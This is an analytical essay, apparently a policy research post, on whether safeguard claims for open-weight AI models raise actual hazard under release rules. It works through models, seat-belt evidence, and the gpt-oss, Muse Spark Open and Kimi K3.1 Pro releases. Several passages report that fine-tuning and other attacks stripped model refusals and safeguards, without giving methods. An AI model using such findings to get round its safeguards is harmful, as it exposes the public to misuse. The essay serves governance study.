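Let c be an AI model's capability and h(c) its hazard without any safeguard, meaning the expected harm from the danger that the rule targets, such as help with biological weapons. The hazard grows with capability. A safeguard truly removes a share s of it, while whoever applies the rule believes that it removes a share ŝ. T is the most risk that the rule tolerates, so the developer may publish if

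$$(1-\hat{s})\,h(c) \le T$$

Suppose the developer always publishes the most capable model the rule allows. Then h(c) equals T/(1 − ŝ), and the hazard people actually face is

$$(1-s)\,h(c) = T\,\frac{1-s}{1-\hat{s}}$$

| | Believed share removed | True share removed | Hazard of the published model without its safeguard | Actual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | T | T |
| Accurate claim | 90% | 90% | 10T | T |
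| Overstated claim | 90% | 50% | 10T | 5T |
| Understated claim | 50% | 90% | 2T | 0.2T |

If the safeguard works as claimed, people are still no safer from the targeted danger, because the release of a more capable model offsets the whole reduction in risk. If the safeguard removes only half of the hazard, people face five times the risk that the rule was meant to allow. They become safer only if the regulator credits the safeguard with less protection than it provides.

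Overestimating a safeguard raises the actual hazard most when the safeguard is believed to be very strong. If a regulator believes that a safeguard removes 99% of the hazard when it really removes 90%, the actual hazard is 10T. If the regulator believes it removes 60% when it really removes 51%, the error is also nine percentage points, but the actual hazard is only about 1.2T.

A regulator may also be unsure whether a safeguard works. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it removes 90% of the hazard and a 20% chance that it fails completely. On average, it removes 72%. If the regulator uses the headline figure of 90%, the expected hazard is 2.8T, with a 20% chance that the hazard is 10T. Using the average instead brings the expected hazard back to T, although a complete failure would still mean a hazard of about 3.6T.

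### Dangers that the safeguard doesn't target

A more capable model may also be better at fraud or hacking, and a safeguard against biological weapons does not reduce those hazards. Suppose these other hazards add 0.3h(c). Without a safeguard, the total hazard is T + 0.3T, or 1.3T. With an accurate claim of 90%, the developer publishes a model whose other hazards are 3T, and the total rises to 4T. A safeguard that works exactly as claimed can therefore triple the total hazard. With the overstated claim the total is 8T, and with the understated one it is 0.8T.

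The figure of 0.3 is arbitrary, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on it. If u is the ratio of untargeted to targeted hazard, an accurate claim changes the total from T + uT to

$$T + \frac{uT}{1-s}$$

This total is larger whenever u and s are both above zero. Even if u is 0.05, a 90% safeguard raises the total from 1.05T to 1.5T.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that a better score on a safety metric may not mean more safety if capabilities also improve, and recommends that researchers report both. But data filtering would do well on both measures, so the useful comparison is between the models that would be published with and without it.

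A rule could avoid the increase by limiting the total hazard. If the limit were 1.3T, a developer with a 90% safeguard could publish a model with an unprotected targeted hazard of 3.25T without raising the total.

The regulator could also deliberately give safeguards only partial credit. In this example, the total hazard falls if the regulator credits the 90% safeguard with less than s/(1 + u), or 69%. With a credit of 50%, the developer can publish a more capable model than before and the total still falls from 1.3T to 0.8T. With no credit, it falls to 0.4T, but the developer then gets no reward under the rule for building the safeguard.

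### When the rule isn't holding the model back

If the developer would have published the 10T model even without a safeguard, because no rule applied or nobody enforced it, a true 90% safeguard reduces the targeted hazard from 10T to T and the total from 13T to 4T. The published model and its total hazard are the same as in the accurate-claim example. The safeguard raised the total hazard in that example because the developer would otherwise have published a less dangerous model, whereas here the developer would have published the same model unprotected.

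Some cases fall in between. A developer whose best model has an unprotected hazard of 3T gains nothing from permission to publish one at 10T. Without a safeguard, it could have published only a weaker model, with a total hazard of 1.3T. With the 90% safeguard, it publishes its best model, so people get a more capable model and the total hazard falls slightly, to 1.2T.

*Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a similar result from a model of AI competition by Robert Trager and four colleagues. Companies that care little about safety may already be at a "performance boundary", where more performance is too expensive to be practical, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that are already fairly careful can still trade a small safety improvement for more performance. A safeguard could therefore do the most good at a company that would have released its model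 anyway.

But that company would have to use the safeguard, and a careless developer may not bother. Filtering has an advantage here because it adds little to the cost of training.

Real developers also have only a few models to choose from, so a stronger claim may not change which model they can release until it reaches a threshold. If the hypothetical Heron has an unprotected hazard of 6T, the rule allows its release only if the regulator believes the safeguard removes at least five sixths of that hazard, or about 83%. Raising the claim from 80% to 85% would therefore be enough to allow Heron's release. A developer just short of the threshold has the most to gain from a test that slightly overstates the safeguard's effect.

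### Safer cars and faster driving

Economists have argued about a similar effect in road safety for half a century. In 1975 Sam Peltzman published *Effects of automobile safety regulation*, a study of seat belts and other devices that US rules required in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman found that they had not reduced deaths overall. They saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians were killed and there were more nonfatal accidents. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, an effect researchers call risk compensation.

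*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes how an airbag can encourage faster driving, because a crash at any given speed is less likely to injure the driver. A driver can stay at the old speed and keep all the extra safety, or speed up until the risk is as high as before. Many would choose something in between, and some could speed up so much that they end up less safe than before. All of these outcomes are possible in theory, so only data can show which is typical.

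Most later studies found a smaller offset than Peltzman had. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) associated the federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths between 1975 and 1978. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, the reverse of Peltzman's pattern. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

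Other evidence is closer to Peltzman's view. Chirinko and Harper's *Buckle up or slow down?* (1993) estimated a substantial but imprecise offset. Winston and colleagues studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They interpreted this as a sign that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster. But only 32 of the accidents in their original sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

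The studies of seat-belt laws use much more data. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) examined US states from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. A few of the paper's tests showed an increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but most did not.

These reductions are much smaller than crash tests would suggest. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that studies based on crashes credit seat belts with preventing 40% to 60% of deaths, while studies of whole populations find about 10%. Riskier driving could explain part of the gap, but careful drivers are also more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look more effective in crash data than they are. The gap therefore doesn't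 measure how much riskier driving offsets the benefit of belts. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chris Strong, Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics accept the theory but disagree about the size of the effect.

The road evidence suggests that people usually keep some of the benefit of a safety device. A release rule could more reliably cancel all of it. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, describe an older theory that people adjust their behaviour to return to their preferred level of risk. Many drivers evidently don't, and they have no written figure to return to. A release rule sets one, T, and a developer that always publishes up to the limit returns to it exactly.

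But developers may vary in their responses as much as drivers do. Vertlib and colleagues found that cars in Israel with warning systems got more speeding tickets, but the effect was evident only among drivers prone to other violations. A developer that already wants to publish its strongest model will make fuller use of a looser limit than one that makes its money from a closed service.

### How competition changes the result

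Rivals give a developer more reason to go to the limit. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that divide their computing power between safety and performance. A company with better performance is more likely to win the race, but a disaster hurts every company. In simpler symbols than theirs, a company's odds of avoiding a disaster are

$$O = A\,\frac{X^{\alpha}}{P^{\theta}}$$

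X is the computing power spent on safety, and P is performance. A measures how productive safety work is, α measures how quickly safety improves with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much capability a company could add after a safety breakthrough. If a breakthrough makes A ten times larger, a company that keeps its safety spending the same can raise performance by a factor of 10^(1/θ) without worsening the odds. That factor is ten if θ is 1 and about three if θ is 2. The harder safety becomes at high performance, the less capability the company can add after the same breakthrough.

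How a company uses the breakthrough depends partly on how close its rivals are. Jensen and colleagues found that a company with a large enough lead can win without giving up safety. When safety and performance conflict strongly, a smaller gap between rivals encourages them to take less care with safety. Publishing a strong model could add to this pressure by helping weaker developers catch up, although Jensen and colleagues did not study open-weight models.

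Lower risk can also prolong a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two companies that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. They can keep racing forever only when the risk of a shared disaster is low. A 90% safeguard raises the threshold in a release rule from T to 10T. If companies also take the safeguard as a sign that disaster is unlikely, they have less reason to slow down before reaching 10T.

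Competition doesn't always drive every competitor to take the maximum risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states and finds that a lagging state in only moderate rivalry with the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

According to *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, competition can erase all the benefit of a safety breakthrough but is very unlikely to make total risk higher than it was before the breakthrough. In the release model, by contrast, total risk rises easily because the safeguard covers only one danger and the release rule does not account for the others, so they grow.

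### What wider access is worth

The analysis so far counts only harm, so any increase in capability looks bad. Studies that count only road deaths have the same limitation, because if drivers trade safety for speed, these studies omit the value of their shorter journeys.

Suppose publishing a model brings a benefit of v·h(c), measured in the same units as the hazard. With an accurate 90% claim, releasing the 10T model instead of the T model leaves the targeted hazard unchanged, adds 2.7T of untargeted hazard and adds 9vT of benefit. The change is worthwhile if the model's general abilities do more good than harm, which requires v to be above 0.3, the ratio assumed for untargeted hazard. With the overstated claim, the targeted hazard also rises by 4T, so v has to be above about 0.74.

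A supporter of the rule could therefore call the accurate-claim case a success, because the limit, T, is meant to keep catastrophic risk at a level society accepts, and within it people should get the most useful models possible. This is a good reply if the untargeted dangers are small or other policies deal with them. It is much weaker if T was just the lowest limit developers would accept before better safeguards existed.

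Only benefits that people couldn't get from an API or an older open model count. The clinic that used Heron to schedule appointments could probably have done so through an API, but hospitals with confidential records and researchers who study a model's internals need the weights. Having the weights also protects users if a developer raises its prices, withdraws a model or stops serving their country.

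The same test applies to the harm. If fraudsters already have a model almost as good as Heron, Heron's release adds little to fraud, and 0.3h(c) overstates the untargeted hazard. Often a release brings both good and bad uses forward by some months, so it should be judged by how much of each happens in that time.

The benefits and harms also fall on different people. The developer and its users get most of the benefit, while a person who never uses the model may lose their savings to someone who does. Peltzman's pedestrians were in a similar position, since they gained nothing from the seat belts. A net benefit doesn't by itself justify imposing the risk on people who don't use the model.

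### What the assumptions hide

The model assumes s is the same for every AI system, but developers usually have evidence from smaller ones. A safeguard that removes 90% of the hazard in the system researchers tested might remove only 80% in the more capable one the developer releases. The actual hazard would then be 2T, even though nobody made a mistake in the tests.

It also treats s as fixed over time. If tampering becomes easier and the share removed falls from 90% to 50% within a year, the hazard rises from T to 5T.

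Nobody can measure s or h(c) directly. A filter can remove most of a model's advantage over random guessing on a biology test without removing most of the hazard. Even an accurate figure could mislead if it were based on the number of attackers stopped instead of expected harm. For example, a safeguard might make nine out of ten attackers give up, while the tenth has the money and skill to cause most of the damage.

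The calculation also covers only one release at a time. If five developers each publish a model at the limit, the combined hazard could be little more than T if every attacker would have used the same model anyway, or as much as 5T if each model helps different people. To limit the combined risk, a regulator would have to set each developer's limit below T, or lower the limit as more models came out.

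## Did the claims cause the releases?

A safeguard widens access only if a developer publishes a more capable model because the safeguard appears to work. Developers' own explanations can't establish this, since a company with several reasons for a release can choose which ones to give. Establishing it requires knowing what each company would have published without a safeguard to cite.

Let p₁ be the chance that a developer publishes a model when it can cite a safeguard, and p₀ the chance when it can't. If having a safeguard to cite never makes publication less likely, the share of such releases that happen because of the claim is

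$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model Heron would have a 90% chance of publishing it if it could cite a safeguard. The claim would account for two-thirds of such releases if the chance without a safeguard to cite were 30%, but only a tenth if it were 81%. Nobody can observe both chances for the same release, so the chance without one must be estimated from indirect evidence, such as what the developer did with earlier models and what its competitors did.

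### The three releases compared

| | gpt-oss | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 5 August 2025 | 15 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Safeguard claimed | Refusal training and less biology data, with no claim that either would last | Extra safety training for use without outside filters | Hacking data removed from the later stages of training |
| Tested against tampering? | Yes, and refusals fell to nearly zero | No fine-tuning test in the announcement | No fine-tuning results reported |
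| Reason given for release | The altered model stayed below High and added little to existing open models | The model met Meta's safety thresholds | The model trails the best closed ones at hacking and can help defenders |
| Abilities published with it | Reasoning and programming close to o4-mini | Programming and long tasks done largely alone | Programming, 3D design, financial research and most of its hacking ability |
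| Likely release without the claim | The same model | Much the same model, perhaps sooner | The version trained with the hacking data |

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against tampering and did not claim that its safeguards would survive. Meta and Moonshot cited safeguards when they announced their models but reported no tampering tests. A company that based an irreversible decision on a safeguard would have good reason to check whether fine-tuning removes it, so the lack of reported tests suggests that the safeguards did not cause these releases. However, a careless company might rely on a safeguard it hadn't tested, and Meta may have run tests that it didn't describe in the announcement.

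The last row is a judgement, firmest for gpt-oss because OpenAI assumed attackers would remove the safeguards. Meta had promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 two months before it reported that the model met its thresholds. If the extra training took up some of that time, the safeguard delayed the release. For Moonshot, the removal probably changed which version it published. If so, the safeguard did a little good and no harm, since people would otherwise have received a model better at hacking.

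### What was known at each date

Qi and colleagues had broken TAR eight months before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and OpenAI's researchers had already found that reducing the biology data made no substantial difference. A study with more encouraging results on filtering came slightly too late to affect the release. The University of Oxford's announcement of that study, which Homeland Security News Wire carried in *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, already lists gpt-oss among recent releases.

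By October 2026 the evidence against safeguards trained into a finished model was much stronger. Hossain and colleagues had compared 21 models and got harmful answers from all of them, and Zloczower and colleagues had weakened every defence they attacked. Meta's extra safety training could be better than those safeguards, but nothing in its announcement shows that it is.

Moonshot had more encouraging research to draw on, but it was about filtering biology content out of the training data from the start. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues had listed it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, with hacking as their example.

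So neither company could have pointed to published research showing that its safeguard would withstand tampering. The claims could still have caused the releases, because the people who approved them only had to believe that the safeguards were reliable. An article in Homeland Security News Wire, written for readers who work on national security, reported that filtering had survived 10,000 steps of attack, and one of its headings called the work a major advance for global AI governance. Someone who knew only that account could have approved a filtered model in good faith.

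### Publishing without a claim

If developers needed evidence of tamper resistance before releasing a model, their technical reports would mention it. Casper and colleagues searched the documentation of ten language models for five kinds of safeguard. They chose the most popular 2025 model from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a language model that year. None of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. Only OpenAI reported tests against tampering. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in no more than three sentences. The reports for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 and two other models mentioned none of the five safeguards.

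The researchers point out that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. Some of the ten models were also small enough that few release rules would have held them back. The larger problem is that the survey covers only published models. It shows that developers can publish without a tamper-resistance claim, but it can't show how many models stayed private because nobody had a good enough safeguard.

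Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have limited reason to develop robust safeguards for open models. If a company needed a convincing safeguard before it could make a valuable release, it would have a strong reason to build one. The lack of investment in safeguards suggests that most developers could already publish what they wanted without one.

Kimi K3 is a closer comparison for K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot released both and built K3.1 Pro on K3. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi found no explicit safeguards against misuse and noted that Moonshot's launch post discussed risks "basically not at all". Moonshot also didn't submit K3 to the voluntary American review, and it published the weights on schedule. Therefore, p₀ was close to 1 for K3. It may have been lower for K3.1 Pro, because an unfiltered version would have been far better at hacking than K3, and Moonshot might have hesitated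 to publish it.

### Commercial and national reasons

Competition alone explains much of the timing. On the day Meta promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, Mark Zuckerberg released a 6,500-word essay arguing for American open models. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), he presented Meta's commitment as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, and argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* repeated the second argument when the weights came out in October. Zuckerberg has also suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret, TechCentral.ie reports, although Meta does the same with Muse Wonder.

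Within three days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. In Scientific American, Kyle Chan explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware, so it can spread further than Moonshot's chips would allow. Moonshot made this easier by publishing some of its software for running large models along with K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

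The licence for K3.1 Pro lets Moonshot share in what other companies earn from the model. Metro Libre reports that companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before they can sell access to the model, and that very popular products must display its name. Moonshot also had reason to impress investors. thezvi cites a Bloomberg report from July that the company planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

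The Chinese government also encourages open release. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July. According to Colville, the World Internet Conference, which a Chinese government agency helps to host, made open source its main theme at its meeting from 2 to 5 November. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The timing may be a coincidence, since Moonshot had set that deadline in October. Still, the company had little reason to expect official disapproval.

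OpenAI's experience shows that safety evidence, and not only competition, can affect when a company releases a model. Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 11 July 2025, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Within a day of that release, Sam Altman announced that he was postponing gpt-oss for more safety tests. OpenAI waited more than three weeks, whereas a company concerned only with its rivals would have hurried. In this case, though, the safety evidence concerned how dangerous the model was without its safeguards.

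### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models might also trail closed ones by a fairly steady interval, whatever developers claim about safety. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the gap at 6 to 12 months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the gap in hacking ability was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025.

The newer estimate comes from short, narrow tasks, and thezvi points out that open models do relatively well on those. On a longer simulated attack, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older.

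thezvi estimated that K3's general ability was at least four months behind that of the best closed models, with six months as his best guess. K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was also about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a lag of about eight months for the part of K3's ability that came from pretraining.

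On that index K3 fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, although Moonshot had cited no safeguard. The gap in hacking also narrowed before Meta or Moonshot made their October claims. Safeguards therefore aren't needed to explain the overall pace of open models.

However, these estimates follow whichever open model is best at the time, so they could miss an effect on a developer that isn't in the lead. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, which doesn't rule out stronger Chinese models. If Meta had kept it private, the gap might not have changed, but people who won't use a Chinese model, or can't run one as large as K3, would have had fewer options.

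The gap also limits how much difference a single claim can make. If another company would have published an equally capable model four months later, a claim that causes a release makes those abilities available at most four months earlier. That can still matter. As thezvi observes, progress has sped up, so a gap of the same length now means a larger difference in ability.

### Evidence that the claims mattered

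The best candidate for a causal effect is Meta, which kept Muse Spark closed in April and cited new safety training when it released a later version with open weights in October. The inference is less secure because Meta has cited safeguards for every form of access, so citing them in October doesn't by itself explain the move to open weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) gave layered safeguards as the reason the April launch was acceptable. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) gave the same reason in June for adding another version to the company's assistant, and Meta gave it again in July for Muse Spark 1.1.

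A defender of the causal account could reply that the October safeguards were of a different kind. The earlier ones depended partly on systems that Meta controlled, which would not have protected a downloaded model. Meta may have been waiting for safety training that worked without them. This is plausible, and would make the training a real condition of release. But the reply depends on Meta having considered open release in April and rejected it on safety grounds, and Meta has never said that it did.

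Moonshot's change is easier to date. It said almost nothing about misuse when it launched K3 in July. The British and American governments then reported that K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting attacks, and American officials spent the late summer debating whether to review open models. In October Moonshot published a rule for releases, described the data it had removed and gave scores for both versions. Z.AI made a similar change. Its 2025 report mentioned none of the five safeguards in the survey, but in 2026 it helped write a risk framework for open models. Both companies began to discuss safeguards when they came under more pressure, but they had already been publishing strong models.

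China's draft export controls probably didn't prompt Moonshot to remove the data. The Indian Express mentions the two together because the ministries proposed the controls a week before Moonshot's announcement. But Moonshot had to choose the training data before it trained the model, and a week is too short to do both, so the draft could have prompted the removal only if the company had advance notice. The draft could still have influenced how prominently Moonshot described the removal.

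Tamper-resistance claims could matter more under future rules. Most of the developers in the survey could publish whatever they liked, so a safeguard made little difference to what they were allowed to release. Under the EU's code of practice, or under the American bill if its final rules covered open weights, a developer might have to convince somebody that its safeguard would last before it could publish. The weak evidence so far that such claims cause releases is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under a strict rule.

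### Marketing for a weak model?

The critic who told O'Brien that filtering tends to come with weak models saw filtering as marketing, an easy way for companies to get credit for openness. O'Brien accepted that someone could accuse Moonshot of exaggerating its safety work, since the effect on its private test was small and the headlines left that out. But he thought K3.1 Pro was too capable to ignore.

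The critic answered that the capable model was the one on Moonshot's own service, and predicted that the weights due in November would be much weaker. The critic thought Meta's Muse Spark Open was another example of this.

Outsiders can check this prediction by running the same tests on a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro and on Moonshot AI's service to see whether they differ. Moonshot had promised "the full model weights". IT之家 reported on 5 November that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models on Agent Arena, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because nearly all of the 17,500 sessions used for the ranking must have taken place before anyone could download the weights.

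If the critic is right, a filtering claim causes little harm even when it leads to a release, because the release spreads few abilities. If the published model is instead as strong as the hosted one, the claim may still be marketing, but for a model with real hacking ability. A company's sincerity about filtering is a separate question from whether its model is harmless, and O'Brien was mainly concerned about the model.

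### Cause, justification and protection

Developers can use a claim about a safeguard in three ways. Suppose Heron's developer would have kept the model behind an API, but changes its mind when the tests seem to show that nobody can restore the virology knowledge. The claim is then a cause of the release. If the developer had already decided to publish for commercial reasons and cites the tests when it announces the model, the claim is a justification. If the developer could publish Heron anyway but hopes the tests will persuade legislators not to ban open models, the claim is protection against a future ban.

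OpenAI made no claim of tamper resistance for gpt-oss, so no such claim caused its release. For Muse Spark Open, justification fits the public record best, because Meta announced its decision before it reported that the model had met the thresholds. The safety training may still have affected the date. For K3.1 Pro, justification and protection both fit better than cause, because Moonshot had already published K3, and it stated its release rule while several governments were considering limits.

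Meta was using safeguards to protect its freedom to publish models well before 2026. The publication Transformer reported in 2024 that Meta's executives had promoted the safeguards for its Llama models in testimony to Congress and to the press. One safeguard, a "safety layer", was an optional download that users had to install themselves. Meta had published several generations of Llama by then, so it can't have needed the safeguards in practice to release those models. The safeguards may have helped Meta stay free to publish the next generation.

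Protection can have legitimate aims. Casper and colleagues write that good safeguards would help people keep the benefits of open models "by avoiding backlash". It can also widen access more than a claim that causes one release. If a claim lowers the chance of a ban by r, and the ban would stop N releases, the expected number of additional releases is

$$r \times N$$

Suppose, to use invented figures, that claims about safeguards reduce the chance of a ban from 20% to 15%, and that the ban would have stopped ten releases. The expected effect is half a release, the same as that of a claim with a 50% chance of causing one release. It therefore isn't enough to ask whether each developer relied on its own claim, because a weak safeguard that reassures legislators could affect models from companies that never used it.

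The effect depends on whether the law could be enforced against the developer. thezvi expected Moonshot to ignore European and Californian rules in practice, and both governments to let it. If he is right, Moonshot gains little from reassuring regulators there, and more from reassuring Beijing or the foreign companies that host its models.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

| Evidence | If the claim is a cause | If it is a justification | If it is protection |
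|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the decision to publish | After the safeguard's test results | Before the results | Either |
| The safeguard fails its tests | The developer holds the model back | The developer publishes and gives another reason | The developer improves whatever regulators check |
| The threat of a ban disappears | Claims continue | Claims continue if customers or the press value them | Claims become rarer |

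The date a company decided to release a model would be the most direct evidence. Meta could publish minutes or memos showing when it decided to release the weights and whether it made the safety training a condition. A court case or official inquiry might force a company to disclose similar records. Public promises are weaker evidence, because a company can promise a release while still intending to cancel it if the tests go badly.

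A model that a developer held back would be even more informative. If Meta had kept private a version that did well commercially but failed its safeguard tests, then published it after improving the safeguard, the claim would clearly have affected the release. Companies rarely announce such failures, but they could say before testing which result would stop a release. OpenAI had such thresholds for gpt-oss in biology but kept them private.

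Researchers can also watch what happens after a safeguard fails in public. FAR.AI reported in November that people could easily bypass the refusals in K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot relies on safeguards when it decides what to publish, its next release should come later, be less capable or have stronger protection. If it publishes on the usual schedule and gives a new reason for doing so, it becomes more likely that the safeguard claims were a justification for releasing the models rather than a cause.

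All of this assumes that the developer did what it claimed. Outsiders often can't verify claims about data filtering. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could one day let a company prove that it left certain data out of a model's training without revealing the rest of the data, but these proofs currently take too much computing to be practical for models with billions of parameters.
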